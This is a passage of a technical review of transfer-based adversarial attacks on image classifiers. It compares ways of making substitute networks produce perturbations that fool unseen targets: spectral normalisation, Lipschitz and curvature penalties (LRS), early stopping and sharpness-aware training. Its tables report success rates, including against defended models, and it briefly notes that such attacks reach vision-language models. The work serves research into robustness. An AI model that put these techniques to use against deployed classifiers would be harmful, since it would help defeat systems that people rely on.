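An attacker has only a limited set of training images, so an attack may score higher on those images than on new ones. Wang and Farnia proved an upper bound on this gap. They considered attacks that maximise the loss minus (λ/2)‖δ‖², a penalty on length like the one in WRM. If λ exceeds the greatest curvature of the substitute's loss, each image has exactly one best perturbation, and it satisfies

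δ = (1/λ) · ∇ℓ(x + δ),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the substitute's loss. Each substitute therefore determines one attack. Small spectral norms limit how much the substitutes, and hence their attacks, can differ from one another, which leaves less room for an attack to fit peculiarities of the training images.

Let P be the product of the substitute's spectral norms s₁, s₂ and so on, and C = P · (s₁ + s₁s₂ + …), the curvature bound from Farnia and colleagues' earlier theorem. Without constants, logarithms and a smaller additive term, the bound is

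(B + P/λ) · (R + K · C/τ²) / n.

Here n is the number of training images, B bounds the overall size of the training data, R measures the capacity of the target class, and K measures how widely each layer of the substitute spreads its weights. The condition λ(1 − τ) ≥ C, with τ between 0 and 1, sets how far λ must exceed C. Since C grows very quickly with the spectral norms, normalisation can greatly reduce the bound, until it is dominated by R, which the attacker cannot control.

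A small gap doesn't imply a high transfer rate. An attack that leaves every image unchanged can have a small gap, but it changes no predictions. Lower spectral norms move the theorem's attacks closer to this case, because Wang and Farnia show that their perturbations have length at most P/λ, a limit that shrinks with P when λ is fixed. The experiments instead keep the perturbation budget fixed.

The limit on length also restricts the theorem to very small perturbations. Since λ must be at least C, no perturbation can be longer than P/C, which equals 1/(s₁ + s₁s₂ + …). For a five-layer network this is 0.2 if every norm is 1, and 0.003 if every norm is 3. The experiments used an L2 budget of 5% of the average image length, and the same rule gave a budget of 2.44 on CIFAR-10 in Farnia and colleagues' work. The theorem also requires the substitute to have smooth activations, which excludes the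 ReLU that AlexNet and Inception normally use.

Even where the guarantee applies, it may be vacuous. If the target class contains networks that can memorise the attacked training images, the attack's training score is close to zero, and a small gap is then almost no use for predicting its score on new images. Wang and Farnia acknowledge the related weakness that bounds of this type cannot directly capture how the training process affects generalisation. The theorem gives a reason to try spectral normalisation, but it cannot explain the transfer rates they measured.

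### Transfer rates with and without normalisation

Wang and Farnia trained AlexNet and Inception substitutes on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and used them to attack VGG-16 and ResNet-18 targets. They trained the substitute and the target on separate halves of each training set. They used PGD adversarial training for the substitutes and ordinary training for the targets, so the experiments measure the effect of adding normalisation to substitutes that are already fairly robust.

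The attacks were a single gradient step, an iterated version of that step, and 15-step PGD. Transfer rates count only test images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The "generalisation error" in the results is the substitute's accuracy on attacked training images minus its accuracy on attacked test images. This differs from the gap in the theorem, which concerns how well the attack works against other networks.

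The table gives the results for PGD with the L2 budget, using the value of β that did best on validation images. Accuracies and transfer rates are percentages, and each cell shows the figure without normalisation, then with it.

| Substitute and dataset | Substitute's accuracy on attacked test images | Generalisation error (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 | Transfer to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
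| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 45.4 → 51.9 | 54.5 → 34.2 | 10.5 → 16.2 | 8.7 → 13.9 |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 44.3 → 50.2 | 50.8 → 25.8 | 10.4 → 15.0 | 8.4 → 13.4 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 21.0 → 28.8 | 78.9 → 60.1 | 22.9 → 32.3 | 26.0 → 35.3 |
| Inception, CIFAR-100 | 25.5 → 25.6 | 60.2 → 49.4 | 30.3 → 33.0 | 27.0 → 30.1 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 54.6 → 61.8 | 29.8 → 19.9 | 21.1 → 27.6 | 22.5 → 29.2 |
| Inception, SVHN | 59.2 → 65.2 | 34.2 → 11.5 | 19.3 → 33.9 | 17.7 → 31.3 |

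Transfer rose in every row. The smallest gain, for Inception on CIFAR-100, could be due to chance, since the reported spread was about ±1.7 points. The other gains are larger relative to their spread.

The fall in generalisation error poorly predicts the gain in transfer. For Inception on CIFAR-10, the error fell by 25.0 points and transfer to VGG-16 rose by 4.6. For AlexNet on SVHN, the error fell by 9.9 points but transfer rose by 6.5.

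Two further checks make the effect more credible. When substitute and target shared a training set, normalising the CIFAR-10 Inception raised transfer to VGG-16 from 12.9% to 18.3%, a gain similar to the one with separate halves. Wang and Farnia also looked only at images for which the attack failed on its own substitute, both with and without normalisation. On these images, normalisation still raised transfer to VGG-16 from 3.7% to 7.7% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and from 2.4% to 10.2% for Inception on SVHN.

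Absolute transfer rates were low, and about five in six of the AlexNet examples still failed against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 after normalisation. Rates were much higher for PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but normalisation with β = 1 gave a smaller relative improvement, raising transfer to VGG-16 from 44.6% to 47.2% for AlexNet and from 41.9% to 49.7% for Inception.

For comparison, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute and fooled ten CIFAR-10 targets at an average rate of 56.1%, with an L-infinity budget of only 4/255. The figures are not directly comparable because the architectures and training data differ, but they suggest that AlexNet and Inception, trained on half the data, were weak substitutes. A method that improves a weak substitute may help a strong one less.

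### How transfer varies with β

Wang and Farnia also report results for values of β from 1 to 3. The table shows two of these series for CIFAR-10 with the L2 budget and VGG-16 as the target.

| β | Inception, PGD: generalisation error (points) | Inception, PGD: transfer (%) | AlexNet, one step: generalisation error (points) | AlexNet, one step: transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50.8 | 10.4 | 50.5 | 8.9 |
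| 3 | 52.0 | 10.3 | 50.4 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 11.0 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| 1.6 | 49.9 | 11.5 | 52.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.3 | 45.4 | 12.5 | 50.4 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 25.8 | 15.0 | 45.1 | 14.7 |

Loose caps (β) on each layer's spectral norm made little difference, and most of the gain came at β = 1.3 and β = 1. This is unsurprising, since the product bound on the Lipschitz constant for five layers is 243 at β = 3, 3.7 at β = 1.3 and 1 at β = 1.

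The AlexNet series contains the best evidence against the generalisation explanation. Both with a cap of β = 1.3 and without a cap, the substitute correctly classified practically all attacked training images and about 49.5% of attacked test images. Its generalisation error was therefore the same in both cases, but the cap raised transfer from 8.9% to 13.2%. With the single-step L-infinity attack, the same cap slightly increased the generalisation error, from 59.6 to 61.0 points, and lowered accuracy on attacked test images from 40.0% to 38.7%, yet transfer rose from 10.2% to 16.9%. Something other than generalisation must have contributed to these gains, possibly the smaller Lipschitz constant or another property that changes with it, such as curvature.

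PGD with the L-infinity budget gives results closer to what Wang and Farnia predict. For AlexNet, a cap of 2 raised the generalisation error from 21.1 to 27.1 points, lowered accuracy on attacked test images from 47.4% to 40.8%, and reduced transfer from 44.6% to 40.4%. Spectral normalisation can therefore reduce transfer if it produces a worse classifier.

These series stop at β = 1, where transfer was usually highest, so they do not show whether a tighter cap would raise it further. For the single-step attack with Inception on CIFAR-100, the generalisation error was lowest at β = 1, but transfer to VGG-16 was 25.0%, lower than the 31.3% at β = 1.3 and the 26.8% with no cap. Transfer to ResNet-18 was still highest at β = 1. The single-step SVHN results add little, because the figures for AlexNet and Inception are identical at five of the six settings, probably because of a copying error.

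### Early stopping

Early stopping limits overfitting without constraining the weights directly. Wang and Farnia set aside 30% of the test images for validation and stopped training when the substitute performed best on them. The table shows the results for L2 PGD attacks on a VGG-16 target, with full training first and early stopping second.

| Substitute and dataset | Substitute's accuracy on attacked test images (%) | Generalisation error (points) | Transfer to VGG-16 (%) |
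|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 45.3 → 51.8 | 51.7 → 7.3 | 12.7 → 19.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 42.1 → 48.7 | 57.9 → 6.1 | 9.8 → 15.4 |
| Inception, CIFAR-100 | 23.1 → 27.1 | 64.6 → 13.7 | 28.3 → 33.0 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.2 → 24.8 | 76.4 → 9.1 | 25.2 → 29.4 |
| Inception, SVHN | 58.5 → 65.4 | 34.1 → 5.7 | 20.7 → 29.8 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 54.1 → 59.4 | 30.7 → 3.0 | 21.1 → 25.6 |

Transfer rose by an average of about 6 points over the six rows, compared with about 7 for spectral normalisation. Gains of this size therefore do not require an explicit Lipschitz constraint, and better generalisation may explain much of the gain from normalisation.

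If so, generalisation error is probably the wrong measure of it. Early stopping reduced that error by an average of 45 points and spectral normalisation by only 18, yet early stopping gave a slightly smaller gain in transfer. Accuracy on attacked test images fits the averages better, since both methods raised it by just under 6 points. But it does not explain the AlexNet results at β = 1.3, where it did not improve.

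Early stopping also does not rule out the Lipschitz constant as the cause. Weights often grow during training, so a network stopped early may have smaller spectral norms than one trained to the end. Wang and Farnia do not report the norms of the early-stopped substitutes.

Adversarial training of the substitute raised transfer more than spectral normalisation did, but slightly less than early stopping. In a comparison with an Inception substitute and a VGG-16 target, Wang and Farnia measured these transfer rates for PGD:

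| Regularisation of the substitute | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| Early stopping | 11.3% | 19.8% |

Spectral normalisation added about 4 points in each column, so its benefit does not depend on adversarial training. But adversarial training alone added 8 points, and early stopping did better than normalisation in both columns.

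### Other explanations and missing controls

Gubri and colleagues attribute the effect of early stopping on transfer to the sharpness of the loss, which they measure by how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change. Sharpness in this sense is different from curvature with respect to the input. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found that transfer peaked shortly after each scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate, as sharpness dropped. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose and transfer fell.

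Gubri and colleagues then used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the network to keep its loss low throughout a neighbourhood of its weights. With an unusually large neighbourhood, SAM raised average transfer on CIFAR-10 to 85.5%, compared with 70.2% for early stopping and 56.1% for full training. On ImageNet, the same method also improved transfer from a ResNet-18 but lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 69.8% to 67.9%, so better accuracy on those images cannot explain the gain. This does not directly contradict Wang and Farnia, who measure generalisation on attacked images. Gubri and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay reduced transfer, so regularisation does not always produce a better substitute.

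*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already proposed that attacks transfer less well when the loss is rough at small scales as a function of the input. It recommends averaging the gradient over points near the image, which smooths the attack without retraining the substitute. Applying this to an unnormalised AlexNet would help show whether normalisation works by smoothing the gradient. If averaging gave the same gain as normalisation, smoothing could explain that gain without any change in what the network had learned.

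Two later theoretical results also favour simpler or smoother substitutes. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives an error bound for attacks on several substitutes at once, and the bound improves when the attacker adds diverse models of low complexity. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a smaller Lipschitz constant brings two models' average losses on the same adversarial examples closer together, which might raise transfer between them. But the losses would also be similar if the attack failed on both models.

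The most useful missing control is a comparison of substitutes that have different spectral norms but the same accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images. The AlexNet results at β = 1.3 come close to this, but they cover only one architecture and dataset, and Wang and Farnia report accuracy only on attacked images. A comparison with weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation would also help, because all three improved accuracy under attack in earlier experiments by Farnia and colleagues without capping the spectral norm. Testing the targets on images with random noise of the same length as the attack perturbations would show how many of their errors require an attack, which matters when the transfer rate is only 10%. Experiments would also need to measure the curvature of each substitute's loss and how closely its gradients match the target's, since a change in either could raise transfer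 without improving generalisation.

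## Attacks made on substitutes fine-tuned with gradient and curvature penalties

Wang and Farnia limited the spectral norm of every layer while they trained the substitute. Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023), in *LRS*, instead fine-tuned an already trained network for ten epochs with a penalty on the steepness of its loss, its curvature, or both. They called the result a Lipschitz Regularized Surrogate (LRS). On ImageNet, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 substitute this way raised the average transfer rate to ten other networks from 27.69% to 69.91%, using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This gain is much larger than any in Wang and Farnia's experiments, although the networks and budgets differ. The reason for the gain is less clear, because fine-tuning changed several properties of the substitute at once.

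### The two penalties

LRS-1 adds λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² to the training loss, where ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss at a training image x and λ sets the strength of the penalty. LRS-2 replaces the gradient with the Hessian to penalise curvature. LRS-F uses both penalties.

Computing these penalties exactly is slow, because training must then differentiate the gradient itself. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which used the gradient penalty as a defence, reports that this more than doubled the training time per batch. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided the extra differentiation by comparing the loss at two nearby points. LRS uses the same finite-difference method. For a short step h in a direction d that raises the loss, LRS-1 penalises

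((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

and LRS-2 penalises

‖∇ℓ(x + hd) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h².

The second formula is the CURE penalty, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had used to defend networks. They measured curvature along the gradient because the loss tends to bend sharply in that direction. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

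Wu and colleagues use the sign of the gradient as d, which changes every input value by the same amount. As Finlay and Oberman explain, this direction approximates the squared L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of its absolute values, squared) rather than the squared L2 norm in the definition of LRS-1. For a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4), the squared L2 norm is 0.30 and the squared L1 norm is 1. The L1 norm suits these experiments because it determines how much a small L-infinity perturbation can raise the loss. It also makes LRS-1 resemble the training loss of the best substitute for attacking linear classifiers in the game of Bose and colleagues, since that loss penalises the sum of the absolute weights.

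The published step sizes leave the scale of the penalties uncertain. For LRS-2 on ImageNet, Wu and colleagues give h = 1.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1, so changing every value by 1.5 would exceed the range from black to white. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used 1.5, but they scaled d to a length of 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a step of length 1.5 changes each value by about 1/255. Wu and colleagues probably scaled d too, although their formulas omit this.

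Neither penalty bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. By the mean value theorem, the change in loss between two points depends on the gradient somewhere on the line between them. Wu and colleagues replace that gradient with the one at the training image, which is accurate only over very short distances. Further away the loss can be steep, as in the earlier one-variable example. Finlay and Oberman trained networks with a gradient penalty and then estimated the Lipschitz constant of the loss over all images. The resulting upper bound on the error rate under L-infinity attacks was 100% at every budget, even though the penalty had made the networks more robust.

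### Transfer rates

Wu and colleagues used a DenseNet substitute and five convolutional targets on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 substitute and ten convolutional targets on ImageNet. They also attacked six defended ImageNet models. Three were Inception-type networks trained on adversarial examples from other networks. The other three altered the image before classifying it, by JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, or a network trained to remove perturbations. The table gives average transfer rates for PGD, in per cent.

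| Substitute | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 | Defended models, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.84 | 64.85 | 27.69 | 3.87 |
| LRS-1 | 58.87 | 91.57 | 64.53 | 27.67 |
| LRS-2 | 64.21 | 93.71 | 67.57 | 29.40 |
| LRS-F | 68.94 | 95.48 | 69.91 | 31.35 |

Either penalty alone produced most of the gain, and adding the second raised transfer by a few more points. The three LRS averages reported for ImageNet are slightly too high. The individual results average 63.7% for LRS-1, 66.9% for LRS-2 and 69.6% for LRS-F. These errors are small compared with the gain over the original substitute.

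Attacks succeeded more often against every ImageNet target after the substitute was fine-tuned. With LRS-F, the success rate rose least for Inception v3, by 34.5 points, and most for ResNet-152, by 49.0 points. The next largest gains were for a wide residual network and ResNeXt, which belong to the same family as the ResNet-50 substitute. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped most where the substitute and target were already similar, but the gain for Inception v3 shows that a shared design isn't necessary.

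Plain PGD on an unmodified network is a weak baseline for transfer. Wu and colleagues also ran six attacks designed to transfer better, all on the original ResNet-50. The best of them, ILA++, averaged 62.9% on ImageNet, about 7 points below LRS-F. LRS-1 was less than a point ahead of ILA++ when the averages are recalculated from the individual results, and it did worse than ILA++ on two of the ten targets.

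Fine-tuning can be combined with these other attacks, because it changes the substitute and they change how the attacker uses it. Admix, for example, averages gradients over copies of the image mixed with small amounts of other images. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, Admix raised transfer by about 11 points over PGD from both the original substitute and the LRS-F substitute, reaching roughly 80% with LRS-F. If LRS helped only by smoothing a noisy gradient, an attack that already averages gradients would probably gain less from it. The similar gains are therefore indirect evidence that fine-tuning also changes something that averaging does not.

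### The empirical local Lipschitz constant

To check that fine-tuning had made the substitutes flatter, Wu and colleagues estimated an empirical local Lipschitz constant. It is the measure that Yang and colleagues had used to compare training methods, but with L2 lengths for both the output and the input change:

(1/n) · Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖.

Here xᵢ is one of n test images, and the maximum is over points x′ within an L-infinity distance ε of xᵢ. The search for the maximum resembles PGD and may miss the steepest point, so the estimate can be too low. Averaging also obscures the images around which the network is much steeper. The constant therefore describes typical behaviour near the data and can't be used to certify robustness.

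| Substitute | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.53 | 976.59 |
| LRS-1 | 0.79 | 57.62 |
| LRS-2 | 0.67 | 53.21 |
| LRS-F | 0.59 | 49.64 |

LRS-F reduced the constant by a factor of about 20 for ResNet-50 and between 7 and 9 for DenseNet, although Wu and colleagues describe the reductions as more than an order of magnitude.

If f stands for the class scores, part of the fall in the constant could come from scaling down the scores, which changes no decision. The substitutes' margins and their accuracy on unaltered images would help to separate this effect from a change in the function's shape, but Wu and colleagues report neither.

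### Three explanations that change together

Wu and colleagues propose three reasons why LRS substitutes produce better attacks. If the loss changes slowly, points around an adversarial example also have a high loss, so a target with a slightly different decision boundary is likely to misclassify the example too. A flatter loss surface also has fewer narrow peaks, so an attack is less likely to climb one that exists only on the substitute. Finally, a perturbation that fools a robust substitute should also fool less robust targets.

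The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because every penalty affects all three properties. LRS-2 penalises curvature, yet it lowered the local Lipschitz constant more than LRS-1, which penalises steepness directly. If the loss has slope g and curvature ν along d, the finite difference in LRS-1 is approximately g + hν/2, so LRS-1 also penalises curvature. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage for a defence, but it makes the comparison between LRS-1 and LRS-2 less informative.

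Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, found a correlation of 0.93 across images between the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input and its size with respect to the weights. Penalising one gradient may therefore reduce the other, and with it the sharpness that Gubri and colleagues consider important for transfer. However, a correlation across images does not show that training a network to reduce one gradient also reduces the other.

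The evidence for each explanation also has gaps. The local Lipschitz constant describes the area around unaltered images, but the first explanation depends on how the loss behaves around the adversarial example, which lies at or near the edge of the perturbation budget. Chen and colleagues object similarly that fine-tuning methods in general smooth the loss at unaltered images, although the attack computes most of its gradients elsewhere. As evidence of flatness, Wu and colleagues show a picture of the loss surface before and after fine-tuning, but they do not measure its curvature.

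The substitutes were also barely robust in the usual sense. PGD fooled the LRS networks themselves on at least 99.7% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and on all at 8/255. Wu and colleagues base their claim of greater robustness on the loss, because PGD examples reached a lower loss on the fine-tuned DenseNet than on the original, but a higher loss on a ResNet-18 target. The lower loss on the substitute could again partly reflect smaller scores.

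CURE had produced much more robustness with the same kind of curvature penalty. A wide residual network fine-tuned with CURE for 20 epochs kept 41.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas the LRS-2 DenseNet kept none. LRS used half as many epochs, and its penalty probably had a weaker effect. On ImageNet, gradient penalties had also given little protection at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman's most strongly penalised ResNet-50 had a top-5 error rate of 95.9%, compared with 98.9% for an undefended network. At 2/255 the difference was much larger, 52.8% against 90.2%.

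A substitute can therefore become much better at producing attacks that transfer while still having almost no robustness to white-box attacks with the same perturbation budget. The high white-box success rates also show that PGD could follow a usable gradient on these substitutes, so the penalties did not just mask it.

### Missing comparisons

Wu and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained substitute, so it is unclear whether an explicit penalty on the gradient or the curvature has any advantage over adversarial training. Adversarial training also lowers curvature, and Wang and Farnia had found that it raised transfer by about twice as much as spectral normalisation.

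The ten extra epochs of training could affect transfer independently of the penalty, since Gubri and colleagues had shown that transfer can change substantially with the learning rate and the stage of training. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that LRS improved transfer over a wide range of penalty strengths, compared with λ = 0. They do not say whether λ = 0 means the original network or one fine-tuned without a penalty, and only a network fine-tuned without a penalty would be a proper control.

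The choice of test images affects what the transfer rates mean. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues sampled 5,000 images that all ten ordinary targets classified correctly. Every error on these targets is therefore due to the perturbation, which makes the substitutes easier to compare. But images that ten networks all classify correctly are probably easier than average, and an attack might succeed more often on a random sample. For CIFAR-10, they used all the test images, so their rates may include errors the targets would have made without an attack.

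The ten ImageNet targets all date from 2019 or earlier, and none is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. The defended models resisted the original substitute well, but they are a limited test because their defences date from 2017 to 2020 and none was trained against strong PGD attacks. Each transfer rate is a single figure with no spread across repeated fine-tuning runs, although chance is very unlikely to explain gains of 30 or 40 points.

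Fine-tuning also requires data, and Chen and colleagues object that methods of this kind assume the attacker has images similar to the target's training images. Wu and colleagues do not describe separate training sets for the substitute and the targets. Wang and Farnia trained their substitutes and targets on separate halves of the data, and the effect of normalisation remained. It is an open question whether the much larger effect of LRS would also remain with separate training data.

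### Earlier work on smoother substitutes

Wu and colleagues claim too much when they describe *LRS* as the first work to connect the internal properties of substitutes with transfer, and when they say that the role of local Lipschitzness had never been explored. In 2018, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* had already linked transfer to the local smoothness of the loss. Wu and colleagues cite it, but as a study of unmodified networks. Chen and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by a different Yang and colleagues with the first theoretical link between transfer, smoothness and gradient similarity.

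Others had also changed how they trained the substitute. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2022 method Distribution-Relevant Attack (DRA) already fine-tuned substitutes to reduce the curvature of the loss. Wang and Farnia had capped spectral norms, and *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) had tested input-gradient and Jacobian penalties on substitutes five months before *LRS* appeared. By October 2023, *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, treated changes to the substitute's training as an established category, with adversarial training and early stopping as examples.

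The contribution of LRS is therefore narrower. Wu and colleagues combine two penalties developed for defence, apply them in a short fine-tuning stage, and test the result on ImageNet with many targets. They do not cite the paper that introduced CURE, so readers may think the curvature penalty is new.

### Replications, transformers and vision-language models

No independent group appears to have repeated the LRS experiments. Chen and colleagues cite LRS but leave it out of their comparison. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) tests ways of modifying transformer substitutes, with seven transformers and six convolutional networks as targets, but LRS is not among the three rival modifications it compares.

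The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers would be harder targets. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 substitute and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice that of the main LRS experiment. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, calculated from their individual results. The momentum attack is a variant of PGD that carries part of each step's direction into the next. PGN averages gradients from points near the current image, and AWT, their own method, slightly changes the substitute's weights for each image.

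| Attack from ResNet-50 | Four convolutional targets | Nine transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| PGN | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| AWT | 81.9 | 61.7 |

All three attacks were about 20 to 25 points less successful on transformers. AWT, which is designed to make the loss flatter around the adversarial examples, beat PGN by about 9 points on transformers, compared with 4 on the other models. Smoothing the substitute might therefore help against transformers too, but AWT changes the weights differently from LRS and needs no training data, so this result doesn't show whether LRS would help.

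Other recent papers show that such a test would have to cover several substitute architectures and several kinds of target. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), an attack that works through a generative image model had an average success rate of 98.4% with a VGG-16 substitute and 89.9% with a ResNet-50, so the choice of architecture can matter a good deal even without a smoothness penalty. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that success against ordinary targets does not always predict success against defended ones. Attacks made on image-only substitutes can also affect vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested attacks from a vision transformer on four such models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen.

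*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) measures the cosine between the input gradients of each target and those of a CLIP substitute, a model trained to match images with captions. This is worth measuring in addition to the substitute's smoothness because, for small perturbations, an attack transfers when its direction also raises the target's loss, which depends on how closely the two models' gradients align. Wu and colleagues did not measure this alignment, so their results do not show whether the penalties brought the substitute's gradients closer to those of the targets or made the attack more effective in some other way.

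## Why mildly robust substitutes transfer best: smoothness and gradient similarity

Regularising a substitute more strongly usually improves transfer, but only up to a point. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that more strongly regularised substitutes produce better attacks on average. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found that adversarial training also improves a substitute when the perturbation budget is small, but not when it is large. This is puzzling because a larger budget regularises the network more.

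*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, attributes both findings to a trade-off. Adversarial training lowers the curvature of the substitute's loss, which helps transfer, but it also makes the substitute's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets, which hurts transfer. Zhang and colleagues use "smoothness" to mean low curvature, and they measure curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss at each image, averaged over images.

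### Gradient similarity

Let F be the substitute and G the target, with losses ℓ_F and ℓ_G. Their gradient similarity at an image is the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients:

S = (∇ℓ_F · ∇ℓ_G) / (‖∇ℓ_F‖ · ‖∇ℓ_G‖).

S is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a short step of length ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about S · ε · ‖∇ℓ_G‖, which is S times the rise from a step of the same length along the target's own gradient.

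Zhang and colleagues measured an average gradient similarity of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. To a first approximation, a step along the substitute's gradient is therefore only 14% as effective as a white-box step of the same length, though the two gradients are still far more similar than two random directions would be.

Curvature determines how far from the image this approximation holds. If the curvature is at most ν, the gradient can change by at most νε over a distance ε, so low curvature matters more when the budget is large.

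Demontis and colleagues had already related transfer to gradient alignment and to the complexity of the substitute, meaning how much its loss varies because of local optima. Smoothness and low complexity are closely related, because a loss with low curvature has room for fewer and wider optima within a given distance. Zhang and colleagues add the claim that training can improve smoothness while worsening alignment.

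### The lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues adapted a lower bound from *TRS* (2021), which also proves an upper bound. They count an attack as transferring if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. After correcting an error in the original proof, they show that the probability of this is at least

1 − γ_F − γ_G − α − [ε(1 + α) − (c_F − ε√(2 − 2S))(1 − α)] / (ε − c_G).

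| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ_F, γ_G | Error rates of the substitute and the target on unaltered images |
| α | Upper limit on the share of attacks that fail on the substitute |
| ε | L2 budget of the attack |
| S | Lowest gradient similarity on any image |
| c_F | Distance along the substitute's gradient that a perturbation must cover to have any chance of fooling the substitute |
| c_G | Distance along the target's gradient that is always enough to fool the target |

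The term c_F depends on the curvature of the substitute's loss. If the loss is nearly linear, a perturbation has to move a long way along the gradient to fool the substitute. Sharp curvature means a perturbation can succeed with less movement in that direction, so its success is weaker evidence of how it will affect another model.

The proof starts by subtracting the probabilities that either model misclassifies the original image, that the attack fails on the substitute, and that it fails on the target. The fraction in the formula bounds the last of these. Most perturbations fool the substitute, so most must reach at least c_F along its gradient. Two unit vectors whose cosine is S lie √(2 − 2S) apart, so a perturbation's distance along the target's gradient can fall short of its distance along the substitute's by at most ε√(2 − 2S).

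For a similarity of 0.2, √(2 − 2S) is about 1.26. If both models are perfectly accurate, every attack fools the substitute, and c_G is zero (close to what Zhang and colleagues assume), the bound simplifies to c_F/ε − 1.26. A perturbation of length ε cannot move further than ε in any direction, so c_F/ε is at most 1 and the bound is at most −0.26. If each model has a 5% error rate and 1% of attacks fail on the substitute, the bound is at most −0.38.

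A negative lower bound gives no information about the transfer rate, because a probability is never below zero. Under the same favourable assumptions, the bound becomes positive only if S exceeds 0.5. The highest average similarity that Zhang and colleagues report between ResNet-18 substitutes and VGG-16 targets is 0.224, and the theorem uses the lowest value on any image, which must be lower still. The bound can therefore guide what to measure, but it is not evidence that smoothness or similarity causes transfer.

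The result is so weak because the proof allows for perturbations that an attacker would be unlikely to choose. At a similarity of 0.2, a perturbation exactly along the substitute's gradient moves the input 0.2ε along the target's gradient, but the proof also allows for perturbations that move it 0.26ε in the opposite direction.

The curvature term also has a technical problem, because Zhang and colleagues define it at the original images, but the proof requires it everywhere between the original and the adversarial example. *TRS* avoids this by using a global limit on how fast the gradient changes. Zhang and colleagues' ResNets also use ReLU, so their scores are piecewise linear and the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss depends only on the steepness of the scores and the network's confidence. Their smoothness measure therefore partly reflects steepness.

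### What changes as the training budget grows

To test the account, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 substitutes on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 substitutes on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The L2 budget for adversarial training ranged from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. They attacked four ordinary targets per dataset, using PGD with L-infinity budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and repeated the training with three random seeds.

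Transfer rose with the training budget at first and then fell. Curvature dropped steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity continued to decline. A budget of 0.01 lowered the similarity with VGG-16 only from 0.141 to 0.139. On this account, small budgets improve transfer because they remove most of the harmful curvature and barely reduce similarity, while larger budgets weaken it because they add little smoothness and reduce similarity further. The best training budget varied with the dataset and the attack budget.

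Zhang and colleagues explain the fall in curvature by assuming that each training image lies at a local minimum of the loss. The worst perturbation of length ε then raises the loss by about νε²/2, so minimising the loss on that perturbation penalises the curvature ν, and doubling ε quadruples the penalty. At real training images the gradient is small but not zero, so the loss also rises by ε times the gradient's length. Adversarial training with a very small budget may therefore act mainly on steepness, like the gradient penalty in LRS.

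Transfer may also decline at large training budgets for the simpler reason that the substitute resists part of the attack, and perturbations that fail on the substitute are less likely to fool the target. On CIFAR-10, an attack that changes every value by 4/255 has an L2 length of 0.87, which is below the largest training budget of 1. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this explanation because they consider their attacks effective enough. Across all their substitutes, the success rate on the substitute was only weakly correlated with transfer, but it might still matter for the most robust ones.

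### Transfer from penalised substitutes and SAM

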